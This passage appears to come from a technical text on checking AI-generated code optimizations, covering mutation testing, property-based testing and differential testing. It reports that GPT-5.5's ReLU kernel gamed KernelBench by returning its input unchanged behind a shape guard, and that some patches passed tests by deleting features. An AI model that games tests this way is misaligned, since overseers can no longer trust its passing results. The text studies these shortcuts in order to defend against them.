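Running time varies with other activity on the machine and with the operating system. Shypula and colleagues measured this variation by timing 500 pairs of identical programs with Hyperfine, a standard benchmarking tool. The "fast" copy appeared 1.12 times as fast as the "slow" one on average, with a standard deviation of 0.36. In the top 5% of pairs it appeared 1.91 times as fast.

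Averaging ratios probably explains part of the 1.12. If one copy takes twice as long as the other, the ratio is 2 or ½ depending on which copy is labeled the slow one, and the arithmetic mean of those is 1.25. The geometric mean is 1, but using it doesn't reduce the spread.

The spread matters more to an optimizer because it keeps whichever candidate looks fastest. With noise like this, each unchanged candidate has a 5% chance of landing in that top group. Among 20 of them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A long search on a noisy machine is therefore likely to report large speedups even if no candidate is faster than the original.

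Shypula and colleagues avoided the noise by running programs in gem5, a detailed processor simulator that gives the same time on every run. Labeling their dataset took more than 42.8 million simulations. The times are for a simulated Intel processor, so an optimizer may learn changes that make programs faster in the simulator but not on real hardware.

Others reduce the noise on real machines. Popescu and Lopes tied each program to one processor core, turned off features that vary the clock speed, and ignored differences within 2%. Ye and colleagues ran the old and new programs in nine pairs, alternated which went first, and compared the medians. Alternating the order keeps a gradual change, such as a processor heating up, from always favoring the same program.

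None of this removes the bias that comes from picking the fastest of many candidates. Timing the winner again, in runs not used to choose it, gives a fairer estimate of its speed.

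## Finding the holes in a test suite with mutation testing

The relation between a reference program and a candidate covers every valid input, but a test suite checks it on only a few. Mutation testing can show some of what the suite misses before anyone runs an optimizer. A tester makes copies of the reference program, puts one small change into each copy, and runs the suite on all of them. Each changed copy is a *mutant*, and a mutant that passes every test is a mistake that the suite would accept. Mutation testing began with test suites, but researchers also apply the idea to proof systems and formal specifications.

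### From change rules to new tests

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose rules for changing code, known as *mutation operators*. Common rules replace + with −, replace < with ≤, change a constant, or delete a statement.
2. Apply the rules to the program, with one change per mutant.
3. Run the tests on each mutant. A test *kills* a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. Mutants that no test kills *survive*.
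4. Count the killed mutants.
5. Read the survivors and work out why each one passed.
6. Add tests that kill them, and repeat.

No test can kill a mutant that behaves exactly like the original, so testers leave these *equivalent mutants* out of the count. If there are *M* mutants, *E* of them are equivalent and the tests kill *K*, the *mutation score* is

*K* / (*M* − *E*).

Suppose a suite tests ReLU, written as max(x, 0), on the single input 0.5. Here are six mutants, with their outputs for that input and for −2:

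| Program | Output for 0.5 | Output for −2 |
|---|---|---|
| max(x, 0), the original | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| min(x, 0) | 0 | −2 |
| max(x, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| x | 0.5 | −2 |
| max(x, −1) | 0.5 | −1 |
| max(0, x) | 0.5 | 0 |

The input 0.5 kills the first three mutants. The last one, max(0, x), is equivalent for ordinary numbers, so the score is 3/(6 − 1), or 60%. More inputs from [0, 1) would not raise the score, because the other two mutants, x and max(x, −1), equal ReLU everywhere in that range. Adding the input −2 kills both and raises the score to 5/5. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, would not have revealed the gap, because the input 0.5 already runs the only line.

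The surviving mutant x is the shortcut that GPT-5.5's kernel used on KernelBench's ReLU problem. The kernel returned its input unchanged on every array the benchmark gave it, so mutation testing could have exposed the hole in the tests before any model used it.

A tester sees the mutant that turns max(x, 0) into x only if the mutation rules include one that replaces a function call with its argument. Just, Jalali and colleagues proposed such a rule in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014) because the usual set lacked it. Even without that rule, the mutant max(x, −1) survives and leads the tester to the same missing input.

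A mutant can also survive because the oracle is weak. With a tolerance of 0.01, the mutant x survives a test on −0.005, so the tester has to tighten the tolerance or choose a number further below zero.

### Two assumptions about mistakes

Real mistakes are often bigger than one changed symbol. In *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), an early account of the method, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward relied on two assumptions to justify testing with such small changes. The *competent programmer hypothesis* holds that programmers write nearly correct programs, so a faulty program differs from a correct one by a few small errors. The *coupling effect* is the claim that tests sensitive enough to detect simple errors also detect most complex ones. Just and colleagues call a complex fault *coupled* to a group of simple ones if any test that catches the whole group also catches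 the complex fault.

An optimizer's program need not resemble the reference program. For example, the optimizer may replace a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A test that expects 15 for *n* = 5 kills the mutants of the loop that start at 2, stop one step early, subtract instead of adding, or drop the addition. The formula also passes this test. Its multiplication overflows for large *n*, but the loop contains no such multiplication, so none of the loop's mutants would lead a tester to try a large *n*.

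The coupling effect fails for the ReLU kernel, because a test that detects the simple fault can miss the same fault behind a guard. Suppose the tester adds a small array containing −2, which kills the mutant x and brings the mutation score to 100%. GPT-5.5's kernel still passes, because its guard on the array's shape sends the small array to the working ReLU.

A test suite that detects most complex faults may be enough when the faults are accidental. But if an optimizer tries a thousand faulty rewrites and the suite detects 99% of them, about ten will pass. Any of those ten that skip work have a good chance of being the fastest candidates.

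Mutating the candidate as well as the reference program helps a little. In GPT-5.5's kernel, changing the number of rows in the guard from 4,096 to 4,097 sends the benchmark's arrays to the working ReLU. The outputs stay the same, so the mutant survives, which shows a tester that no test distinguishes the special case from the general one. But a correct fast path produces the same kind of survivor, so a person or a proof still has to show that the special case is correct.

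### How well mutants stand in for real faults

Studies of the coupling effect have mostly used faults that programmers made by accident. Just and colleagues collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs with 321,000 lines of code. For each fault, they compared the developers' test suite with and without a single test that exposed the fault. If the fault is coupled to mutants, the suite should kill more mutants with that test than without it. They used 230,000 mutants, and adding the test increased the number killed for 73% of the faults.

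Part of that result comes from coverage, because a test that runs new code usually kills mutants there whatever the fault is. The extra test killed new mutants in 94% of the 222 comparisons where it added coverage and in 59% of the 258 where it didn't. Without added coverage, it killed only two new mutants on average.

The other 95 faults had no coupled mutant. Better or additional rules could have produced one for 32 of them, but the researchers found no suitable rule for the remaining 63. Developers had fixed 37 of those 63 by changing or reimplementing an algorithm. Another four involved overflow, underflow or NaN.

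An optimizer is especially likely to make mistakes like these. It routinely replaces algorithms, and the unstable variance formula and the ReLU that loses NaN are both numerical errors. The 73% figure is therefore probably too high for an optimizer's mistakes, even ignoring that the optimizer selects for code that passes the tests.

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites by machine and found that suites with higher mutation scores detected more real faults, a stronger link than the one for line coverage. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that a larger suite kills more mutants and finds more faults simply because it contains more tests. They studied 231 faults in Java programs and 68 in C programs. For each fault, they drew 10,000 random suites of varying size and another 10,000 at each of several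 fixed sizes. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when size varied, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 when size was constant.

High scores still helped detect faults. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring tenth of suites with random suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites' detection rate was higher by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java faults and 46 for the C faults. They found no significant improvement for 93 of the Java faults and 9 of the C faults.

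Most mutants have little to do with any particular fault, which may explain both results. Only about 1% of the mutants behaved much like the fault under study, so a suite's score mostly reflects mutants that don't resemble it. Half of the faults did have at least one mutant that matched them closely.

*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which shares four authors with the 2014 paper, argues that researchers should not hold suite size constant at all, because the comparison is unrealistic. It cites earlier work in which large suites with low scores and small suites with high scores could not be achieved in practice.

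The dispute matters most to researchers who use mutants to compare testing methods. Someone preparing a suite for an optimizer needs the score less than the surviving mutants, each of which is a specific wrong program that the suite accepts. A rise in the score from 70% to 80% is weak evidence of safety, because the one mutant that resembles the optimizer's next shortcut may be among the 20% that still survive.

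### Functions that tests run but do not check

An optimizer can make a program faster by deleting code, so some mutants should delete code too. The tester empties one function at a time and, if the function must return a value, makes it return a fixed one such as 0. A function is *pseudo-tested* if the tests run it but still pass after the tester removes its body.

Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner coined the term "pseudo-tested" in 2016. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) repeated their study on more than 28,000 Java methods in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-Tested Methods*, and found pseudo-tested methods in every project they examined. They studied 101 of these pseudo-tested methods by hand and concluded that developers would not think most of them worth another test.

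That judgment makes sense when nobody is looking for code to delete, but an optimizer is looking for code to delete. Deleting a function that takes a fifth of a program's running time requires no skill and speeds up the program by 25%, slightly more than making the function ten times as fast would. Many GenProg patches and some GSO patches passed their tests by deleting features.

Emptying functions also takes little compute, because it creates one mutant per function instead of several per line. A tester can sort the pseudo-tested functions by their share of the running time and write tests for the slowest first, since an optimizer would speed up the program most by deleting those.

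Smaller deletions are also useful. In the study by Just and colleagues, mutants with a deleted statement were among those most often coupled to real faults. Mutation tools usually did not delete statements that control what runs next, such as `return` and `break`, and representing 12 of the uncoupled faults would have required such deletions.

### When a survivor is a valid optimization

Testers regard equivalent mutants as a nuisance. No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs behave the same, so people spend time on survivors that no test could kill. For an optimizer, an equivalent mutant that runs faster is a valid optimization. For example, deleting a check that can never fail keeps the results the same while the program does less work.

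Mutation testing changes a program and uses the survivors, the changed versions that still pass every test, to find missing tests. An optimizer in effect also produces survivors, but it keeps the fastest one. Both uses require checking whether a survivor is equivalent to the original program, and the test suite cannot settle this because every survivor passes it.

Whether a mutant is equivalent also depends on the relation the candidate must satisfy. The mutant max(0, x) is equivalent to max(x, 0) for ordinary numbers, but Python's built-in `max` returns NaN for max(NaN, 0) and 0 for max(0, NaN). If the relation covers NaN, swapping the arguments is a fault. The ReLU suite then has six mutants to kill instead of five, and the inputs 0.5 and −2 kill five of them, for a score of 83%.

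Even random changes often survive a test suite. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2014) made random edits to 22 programs, and more than 30% of the edits left every test passing. This share was only weakly related to test coverage. They took the result as a sign that software tolerates change well. For an optimizer, it means that many edits will be accepted and can be built on. Some of these edits are equivalent to the original code, while others change behavior that the suite fails to check.

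### Mutation testing at Google and Meta

Mutation testing long took too much computing time for large programs, since each mutant needs its own test run. Google has used it since 2014 by mutating only the code that a developer is changing. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's system, which shows surviving mutants to the developer and reviewers during code review. It makes at most one mutant per line, only on lines that the tests already run, and shows at most seven per file. One per line is usually enough, because the tests usually catch either all the mutants on a line or none of them.

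Most mutants are not worth a developer's time. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports that Google raised the share of mutants that developers considered productive from 15% to 89%, partly by using rules to suppress unhelpful ones.

Petrović and colleagues had data on 14.7 million mutants. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they added when they changed it, a pattern absent from projects that used only line coverage. Fewer new mutants survived in those files over time. The researchers also examined past fixes of high-priority faults and concluded that the system would have shown relevant surviving mutants when the faults entered the code. Projects chose whether to use mutation testing, so some of the difference may come from the teams that opted in, though the researchers checked and rejected several other explanations.

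Google's suppression rules suit human programmers better than optimizers. For example, they exclude logging statements from mutation because developers rarely want tests for them. But an optimizer can speed up a program by deleting its logging. A tester preparing for an optimizer should turn off such a rule wherever callers or operators rely on the code it excludes.

Meta uses a language model to create mutants with a particular kind of fault. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) describes ACH, a system used to guard against privacy faults in Meta's Android apps. ACH gave Llama 3.1 70B a description of the privacy concern and an earlier fault, and prompted it to add a similar fault to a class (a unit of code). If the mutated class still passed its tests, the model judged whether it was equivalent to the original. If it judged them different, it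 wrote a test that the original passed and the mutant failed.

From 10,795 classes, ACH produced 9,095 mutants that passed the existing tests. It classified 4,660 of them as not equivalent to the original code and generated 571 new tests. Of these, 277 added no line coverage, so a system that selected tests only by added line coverage would have discarded them. In trials with Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, though they considered only 36% relevant to privacy.

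The model made more equivalent mutants than fixed rules do. A quarter of its mutants were trivially identical to the original code, while Foster and colleagues put the usual rate for all equivalent mutants at 10% to 15%. Once simple preprocessing had handled the trivial cases, 95% of the mutants the model called equivalent were equivalent, and it identified 96% of all equivalent mutants. That is accurate enough for choosing where to write tests, where a wrong verdict leads only to a missed test or some wasted effort, but not for accepting an optimization, where calling a faulty program equivalent lets the fault through.

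The same design could target optimizers if the description of the concern specified changes that make the program faster and still pass the existing tests. The model would then look for shortcuts before the optimizer did, and each one it found would lead to a new test that catches it.

### Test suites written by AI

People increasingly ask coding agents to write the tests too. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measured how well agents do this for 165 open-source command-line programs. The agents received a description of each program, typically more than 5,000 words long, but not its code. The researchers then ran the agents' tests on an average of 74 mutants per program, each breaking a single requirement. A reference test suite kills every mutant, so a perfect score was possible.

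Claude Opus 5 had the highest mutation score of the six models, at 55.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 50.1%. The other four scored below 40%. Most of the tests were correct, with 96.1% of Opus 5's passing on the reference program. The models could also write the programs, with GPT-6 Astra's implementations passing 92.7% of the reference tests.

Many of the agents' tests covered the main behavior but missed combinations of inputs. One program searches for patterns in several files, and one mutant ignored the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the search with only one file, so the mutant survived. Other tests had weak oracles. Another mutant of the same program produced a script for the wrong command shell, but Opus 5's test still passed because it checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands.

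Optimization tasks come with a working reference program, but access to one barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol. When Egashira and colleagues gave it the program to run as well as the description, its score rose from 37.7% to 38.1%. The agent could find the right output for any input, but it still had to think of inputs that would reveal bugs.

These scores are lower than ordinary mutants would give because the researchers favored mutants that only one reference test could kill. But an optimizer's surviving mistakes are also hard to detect, so these difficult mutants may be more relevant.

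Showing a model the surviving mutants helps much more. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) tested this on four Python modules. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote an initial test suite, then a second call to the model, the critic, received the surviving mutants and wrote tests to kill them, for up to four rounds. A new test counted only if it passed twice on the original code, and Otterson determined which mutants died by running the tests, not by asking a model. Starting from 20 fixed suites, five for each module, the critic killed an average of 78% of the survivors, with a 95% interval of 59% to 94%.

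The results varied widely by module. The critic killed 99% of the survivors on one module, but on another it killed exactly 5 of 10 in all five runs and stalled on mutants that involved numerical tolerances. When Otterson used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as the critic, starting from the same suites, it killed all 10 in four of the five runs. The five mutants that the first critic left were therefore not equivalent, although a tester might have concluded that they were from the first critic's results alone.

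GPT-5.6 Terra also did better overall, but one run accounted for 59% of the extra kills. In that run, the system rejected two of Claude's replies, one for its format and one for reaching the length limit. An earlier analysis had shown a far larger advantage for GPT-5.6 Terra, mainly because the system had cut off Claude's long replies without reporting it.

Other researchers train models to write stronger tests from the start. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a small model only when a new test killed a mutant that its earlier tests had missed. The model scored 74.0% on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python problems, compared with 45.5% for an earlier model trained to write tests, and used fewer tests. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) also rewarded small suites. On a different benchmark, it scored 49.9% with an average of 2.6 tests per function, while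 *MIST-RL* scored 31.3% with 4.7. In a sample of 100 functions, more tests added little beyond a median of three per function. This number ranged from one to fourteen, and neither a function's length nor its complexity predicted it.

A large gain in mutation score can bring only a small gain in choosing correct programs. Zhu and colleagues used their tests to choose among ten candidate solutions to each HumanEval+ problem. The tests' mutation score was 28.5 percentage points higher than that of the earlier model's tests, but the accuracy of the choice improved by only 3.05%. The candidates were ordinary attempts at the problem, not programs that a search had selected for passing the tests.

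## Writing properties that hold for every input

Mutation testing improves a test suite one input at a time, as the tester looks for an input that kills each surviving mutant. Property-based testing starts from a general statement about the program, such as "the output is in order", and a tool checks the statement on many inputs that it generates. The tester no longer has to think of each input, but must find a set of statements that only correct programs satisfy. If a wrong program satisfies them all and runs faster than the correct ones, an optimizer may choose it for its speed.

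### From a property to a small counterexample

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced the method with a tool of the same name for the programming language Haskell. Programmers have since built similar tools for many other languages, including Hypothesis, the most popular one for Python.

A *property* is a condition *Q* that relates an input to the program's output. If *P* describes the valid inputs, a program *f* has the property when

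for every input *x*, if *P*(*x*), then *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so the tool samples:

1. The tester writes the property as a short piece of code that returns true or false.
2. The tester writes a *generator*, code that produces valid inputs at random.
3. The tool draws an input, runs the program and checks the property. By default, both QuickCheck and Hypothesis do this 100 times.
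4. If the property fails, the tool *shrinks* the input. It tries simpler versions, keeps any that still fail, and stops when it can't find a simpler one.

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a faulty sorting program. It takes the first number in a list, sorts the smaller and larger numbers separately, and joins the three parts, but it leaves out any other numbers equal to the first. The property is that the output is in order and contains every number exactly as often as the input does. If the tool draws [7, −3, 12, 7], the program returns [−3, 7, 12], which is missing a 7, so the property fails. The tool can remove −3 and 12 and the property still fails, but if it removes either 7, the program sorts the list correctly. It is left with [7, 7], which makes the mistake easy to see.

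Shrinking also moves numbers toward zero. In *How to Specify It!*, Hughes (2020) tested the false claim that reversing a list leaves it unchanged, and QuickCheck almost always reported the counterexample [0, 1]. A counterexample needs two different numbers, and 0 and 1 are the smallest.

The generators that produce test inputs need as much care as the properties. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list. They generated random lists and discarded those that were out of order. Short lists are more likely to be in order by chance, so only 19 of 100 tests used a list with more than one element, and a faulty function could easily pass the rest. They fixed this with a generator that builds ordered lists directly.

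### Four kinds of property

Beginners often struggle to think of properties, so Hughes sorted them into kinds. His example is a binary search tree, which stores values under keys and keeps the keys in order to make lookups fast. Four of the kinds cover most uses:

- An *invariant* says that every result is well formed. After an insertion, the tree's keys are still in order.
- A *postcondition* relates the result of one call to its arguments. After storing a value under a key, looking up that key returns the value, and looking up any other key returns what it did before.
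- A *metamorphic relation* says how the output must change when the input changes. Inserting two different keys in the opposite order must give a tree with the same contents.
- A *model-based property* compares the result with that of a simpler program. Here the model is an ordinary list of keys and values.

Hughes planted eight bugs in the tree's code, one at a time. The invariants missed five of them, which is unsurprising, since a program that always returned an empty tree would satisfy every invariant he wrote. For each of the other three kinds of property, every bug made at least one property fail.

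Averaged over seven of the bugs, a postcondition failed after 77 random tests, a metamorphic relation after 56, and a model-based property after 5.8. For a bug in the operation that merges two trees, the postcondition failed after 50 tests and the model-based property after 8.4, although the two are logically equivalent. The postcondition looked up one random key after each merge, while the model-based property compared the whole tree. An optimizer's mistake may affect only a small part of a large output, so it is worth checking all of it.

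Conditions that exclude awkward cases also hide bugs. Hughes wrote two versions of the relation about insertion order. The version that applied only when the two keys differed caught one bug, while the version that also specified the result for equal keys caught three.

A model has to be simpler than the program it checks. Hughes warns against copying the program's logic into its tests, because the copy takes a lot of work to write and is likely to contain the same misconceptions. In an optimization task, the reference program already serves as a model. Other kinds of property are still useful because they can reveal mistakes in the reference program and can leave details unspecified when no caller needs them.

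### Programs that satisfy a weak property

A sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies the property "the output is in order" and runs faster than almost any other program. *Beyond Superficial Tests* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) gives another example, a program that ignores the values in the input and returns a list of the same length containing 0, 1, 2 and so on. Requiring the output to have the same elements as the input rules out both programs.

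The phrase "the same elements" also needs a careful definition. The introductory example in the Hypothesis documentation compares the input and output as sets, which ignore repetition, so it accepts a program that drops duplicates. Given a list of a million numbers with only a thousand different values, that program would sort only a thousand numbers. Checking that each number occurs equally often in the input and output rules out this shortcut.

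Each property accepts some set of programs. Let *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ be those sets for *n* properties, and let *I* be the set of programs with the intended behavior. If every property is correct, in the sense that every program in *I* satisfies it, then

*I* ⊆ *A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ ⊆ *A*ⱼ for each *j*.

Li and colleagues state the same relation for sets of input-output pairs. Adding a correct property can only shrink the specification gap, and the gap closes when the properties together determine the output for every valid input. The optimizer can still choose among the programs that compute those outputs.

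### Three properties that determine ReLU

ReLU is simple enough to work through completely. Let *f* be a function on the real numbers, and consider three properties:

- *Sign*: *f*(*x*) ≥ 0.
- *Choice*: *f*(*x*) is either *x* or 0.
- *Difference*: *f*(*x*) − *f*(−*x*) = *x*.

Sign is an invariant, choice is a postcondition, and difference is a metamorphic relation. The table shows which of them hold for ReLU and for four other functions:

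| Function | Sign | Choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(x, 0), which is ReLU | holds | holds | holds |
| x | fails | holds | fails |
| 0 | holds | holds | fails |
| min(x, 0) | fails | holds | holds |
| log(1 + eˣ) | holds | fails | holds |

The sign property rejects the program that returns its input unchanged, but it accepts one that always returns 0. The choice property accepts both. Only the choice property rejects softplus, the last function in the table, which is a smooth approximation of ReLU used in some neural networks. Any two of the properties together therefore accept some wrong function.

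ReLU is the only function that satisfies all three properties. For any *x* > 0, the choice property means *f*(−*x*) is either −*x* or 0, and the sign property rules out −*x*, so *f*(−*x*) = 0. The difference property then gives *f*(*x*) = *x* + *f*(−*x*) = *x*. At zero, the choice property gives *f*(0) = 0.

Checking these properties would have exposed GPT-5.5's kernel even on KernelBench's own inputs. Those inputs contain no negative numbers, so returning them unchanged satisfies the sign and choice properties. But checking the difference property requires a second call on the negated array, which has the same shape and so triggers the same shortcut. The kernel returns −*x*, and the difference is 2*x* instead of *x*. A metamorphic relation can test a program on inputs that the generator never produces.

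The generator still needs to produce negative numbers. If it draws only from [0, 1), the function min(*x*, 0) passes all three checks. The function returns 0 for *x* and −*x* for −*x*, which satisfies the difference property, and none of the checks tests the sign of the second result.

The proof also assumes real numbers. PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN for NaN, which violates all three properties because any comparison or equality test with NaN is false. A tester could exclude NaN from the generated inputs, but the properties would then accept a ReLU that turns NaN into 0. A fourth property, that the output must be NaN wherever the input is NaN, would rule out that ReLU.

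Properties can determine a function without giving a formula for it. Claessen and Hughes note that two laws determine how to reverse a list. A list with one element is its own reverse, and the reverse of two joined lists is the reverse of the second followed by the reverse of the first. Applying these laws repeatedly breaks any list into single elements. The better-known law that reversing a list twice restores it is much weaker. Hughes points out that a program that returns the list unchanged also satisfies it.

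Specifications sometimes leave the optimizer freedom on purpose. The two sorting properties determine the output for a list of whole numbers, but not for a list of customers sorted by age, because two customers of the same age can come in either order. If callers don't care about that order, the optimizer may use whichever sorting method is fastest. If they rely on ties keeping their original order, every program that reorders ties falls in the specification gap, and the specification needs another property to exclude those programs.

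### Property tests on real software

The most direct comparison with ordinary tests is *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025), which studied 426 Python programs that use Hypothesis and ran mutation testing on 40 of the projects. The average property-based test caught about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, which checks hand-picked examples.

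That ratio compares single tests, but each property-based test runs the program on many inputs. Of the mutants that property-based tests caught, 76% failed within the first 20 inputs. Tests that looked for exceptions, checked types or checked that a collection contained something were over 19 times as effective as other property-based tests. These are weak properties, so many of the mutants probably crashed or returned something obviously wrong. The results may not carry over to an optimizer's candidates, which have usually passed some tests already and whose remaining mistakes are less obvious.

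AI agents can now write property-based tests in bulk. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, propose properties, test them and report bugs. It wrote 984 reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of them, drawn from the 80% that a model had ranked highest, and judged that 56% described valid bugs and 32% were both valid and worth reporting. They estimate the cost at about $10 per valid bug.

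One of those bugs was in NumPy. The Wald distribution produces only non-negative numbers, but NumPy's generator for it sometimes returned negative ones because it subtracted nearly equal numbers and lost most of the digits. GPT-5.5's one-pass variance formula has the same weakness. Checking that samples were non-negative exposed the NumPy error without requiring anyone to know the correct sample.

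*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) tried the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs. Four of them could be tested through Python, like the packages in the earlier study, but the compilers GCC and Clang, the databases PostgreSQL and ArangoDB, and the system programs OpenSSH and cronie could not. Of the 180 bug reports the researchers filed, maintainers confirmed 65 as new bugs, rejected 3, and had not yet answered 68. The other 44 matched bugs that other people had reported after the model's training data ended.

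Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The other 156 were wrong results, which are harder to notice and closer to what an optimizer's shortcuts produce. One example came from cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. According to its manual, one setting means every second day starting from Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual's rules, compared it with the times that cronie listed, and found that cronie had added midnight on Monday.

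The programs' existing tests had missed these bugs, so the properties covered behavior that those tests did not. But programmers had made the mistakes by accident, and neither study tested properties against programs that a search had selected for satisfying those properties.

### Trivial properties, wrong properties and narrow generators

AI-written properties can be too weak to reject many incorrect programs. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests for 16 short programs with known bugs. One program computed Fibonacci numbers, and a property required only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 would satisfy that property. The test still counted as catching the bug, because the Fibonacci program was so slow on larger inputs that the test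 timed out.

Li and colleagues' system, PROBE, looks for such weaknesses before relying on a property. One AI agent writes the property, and another tries to write a wrong program that satisfies it, such as a sorting program that drops the last element. If the wrong program passes, the system strengthens the property and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. Each wrong program that passes lies in the specification gap, so the second agent searches the gap before an optimizer does, though it doesn't look for speed. Turning this step off lowered the mutation score by 7.5 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

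A property can also wrongly reject a correct program. Li and colleagues had three annotators review 20 tests from each of four systems. They found all 20 tests from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code valid, along with 19 from PROBE, 14 from GPT-5 with access to related code, and 13 from DeepSeek-V3.2 on its own. But Claude Code's tests had a lower mutation score than PROBE's (70.8% versus 78.0%). Cautious properties are more likely to be correct but may catch fewer bugs.

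Many wrong properties come from misunderstanding what the programmers intended. The agent that Maaz and colleagues used reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The function's maintainers replied that this was intended and came from the difference between calendars. In the later study, Naziri and colleagues sampled 30 distinct failures of the agent's tests and found that only 9 were real bugs.

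In an optimization task, many wrong properties are easy to filter out because they usually fail on the reference program. When a property fails, someone has to decide whether the property or the reference program is wrong, but they can do so before the search begins. Trivial properties pass on the reference program, so finding them requires testing them on mutants or other programs known to be wrong.

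Input generators that are too narrow may be a bigger problem than bad properties. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries that ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger. They then told eight models to write property-based tests, which found between 42% and 83% of the bugs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 doing best. In a sample of the failures, 31% came from a filter that discarded the inputs that would have revealed the bug, and another 31% came from a generator with the wrong range.

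Tanaka and colleagues saw the same mistake with a program that returns one of two values depending on whether a number is prime. The program gave the wrong answer for zero and negative numbers, but every generator started at 1, so the property-based tests missed the bug. Example tests written by the same model included 0, −1 and −7 and caught it. Each kind of test caught 11 of the 16 bugs, and together they caught 13. The sample is small, but it suggests keeping some hand-picked examples alongside the properties.

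### When the optimizer writes its own properties

If one model writes both the candidate and the properties used to check it, the same misunderstanding may end up in both, much as Hughes warned about programmers who copy their code into their tests. If the model reads its own candidate to decide what the program should do, the properties will describe the candidate. For a ReLU candidate that returns its input unchanged, the model could write "the output has the same shape as the input" and "larger inputs never give smaller outputs". Both properties are true of ReLU, but the incorrect candidate also satisfies them.

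The model can also weaken a check that has failed. In both bug-finding studies, the agent reviews each failure and revises the test if it decides the failure is a false alarm. While testing a PyTorch function that rearranges arrays along chosen dimensions, the agent found that the function failed when the list of dimensions was empty. It reported the failure but excluded empty lists from its final test. Naziri and colleagues therefore recommend examining an agent's reports as well as its final tests, and recording the inputs it excludes.

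Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to hide the failure. Its instructions say that when a generator cannot cover exactly the valid inputs, it should leave some out rather than include invalid ones. That makes sense for an agent that files bug reports, since an invalid input wastes a maintainer's time. The tradeoff is different when deciding whether to accept an optimization. Including an invalid input may cause the checks to reject a correct candidate, so the code stays slower than it could be, while leaving out a valid input may cause them to miss a shortcut that fails on it.

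It is safer to have a person or a separate model write the properties and generators from the documentation and the callers' code before the search starts, and to prevent the optimizer from editing them. The optimizer can still propose more properties during the search. An extra property can only shrink the set of accepted programs, so the main risk is rejecting a good candidate. Removing a property or narrowing a generator can enlarge that set, so someone other than the optimizer should approve those changes.

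## Comparing the old and new programs on generated inputs

Someone has to write every property, and a wrong program may still satisfy them all. In an optimization task, the old program already gives an output for every input, so a tester can compare the new program with it. In *differential testing*, a tool generates inputs, runs both programs on each one and reports any difference in their outputs. Researchers have used this method for decades to find bugs in compilers, which also rewrite programs to make them faster.

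### The reference program as the oracle

A computer can generate millions of test inputs, but checking the program's output on each one requires knowing the right answer. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones the "test oracle problem". McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, avoided it when testing C compilers by giving the same random program to several compilers and examining only the cases where the results differed. In software that people already use, few tests produce a difference, so the method uses computer time to save human effort.

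McKeeman also suggested comparing an old program with its replacement. A company that retires a compiler needs the new one to behave as its customers expect, so the comparison should flag every changed result, whether or not the old result was correct. An optimizer's candidate is also a replacement, and it is wrong by definition if it differs from the reference program in a way the chosen relation forbids. When several compilers disagree, by contrast, a person has to work out which one is wrong. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, reports that Google's engineers also run two versions of a program on the same input.

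The comparison covers a finite number of inputs, as any test suite does, but it can cover far more. An optimizer also cannot store the answers to inputs that the tool has not generated yet.

### Generating inputs that reach the real work

Random characters almost never form a valid C program, so feeding them to a compiler tests little beyond its error messages. McKeeman built generators at seven levels of quality. The lowest produced random characters, and higher ones produced correctly spelled words, then correct grammar, then matching types. The highest produced programs that ran without breaking the rules of C and printed enough of their results to reveal differences. Even the low levels exposed bugs, including one compiler that crashed on the number `1E1000` and another that rejected the valid expression `1==1==1`.

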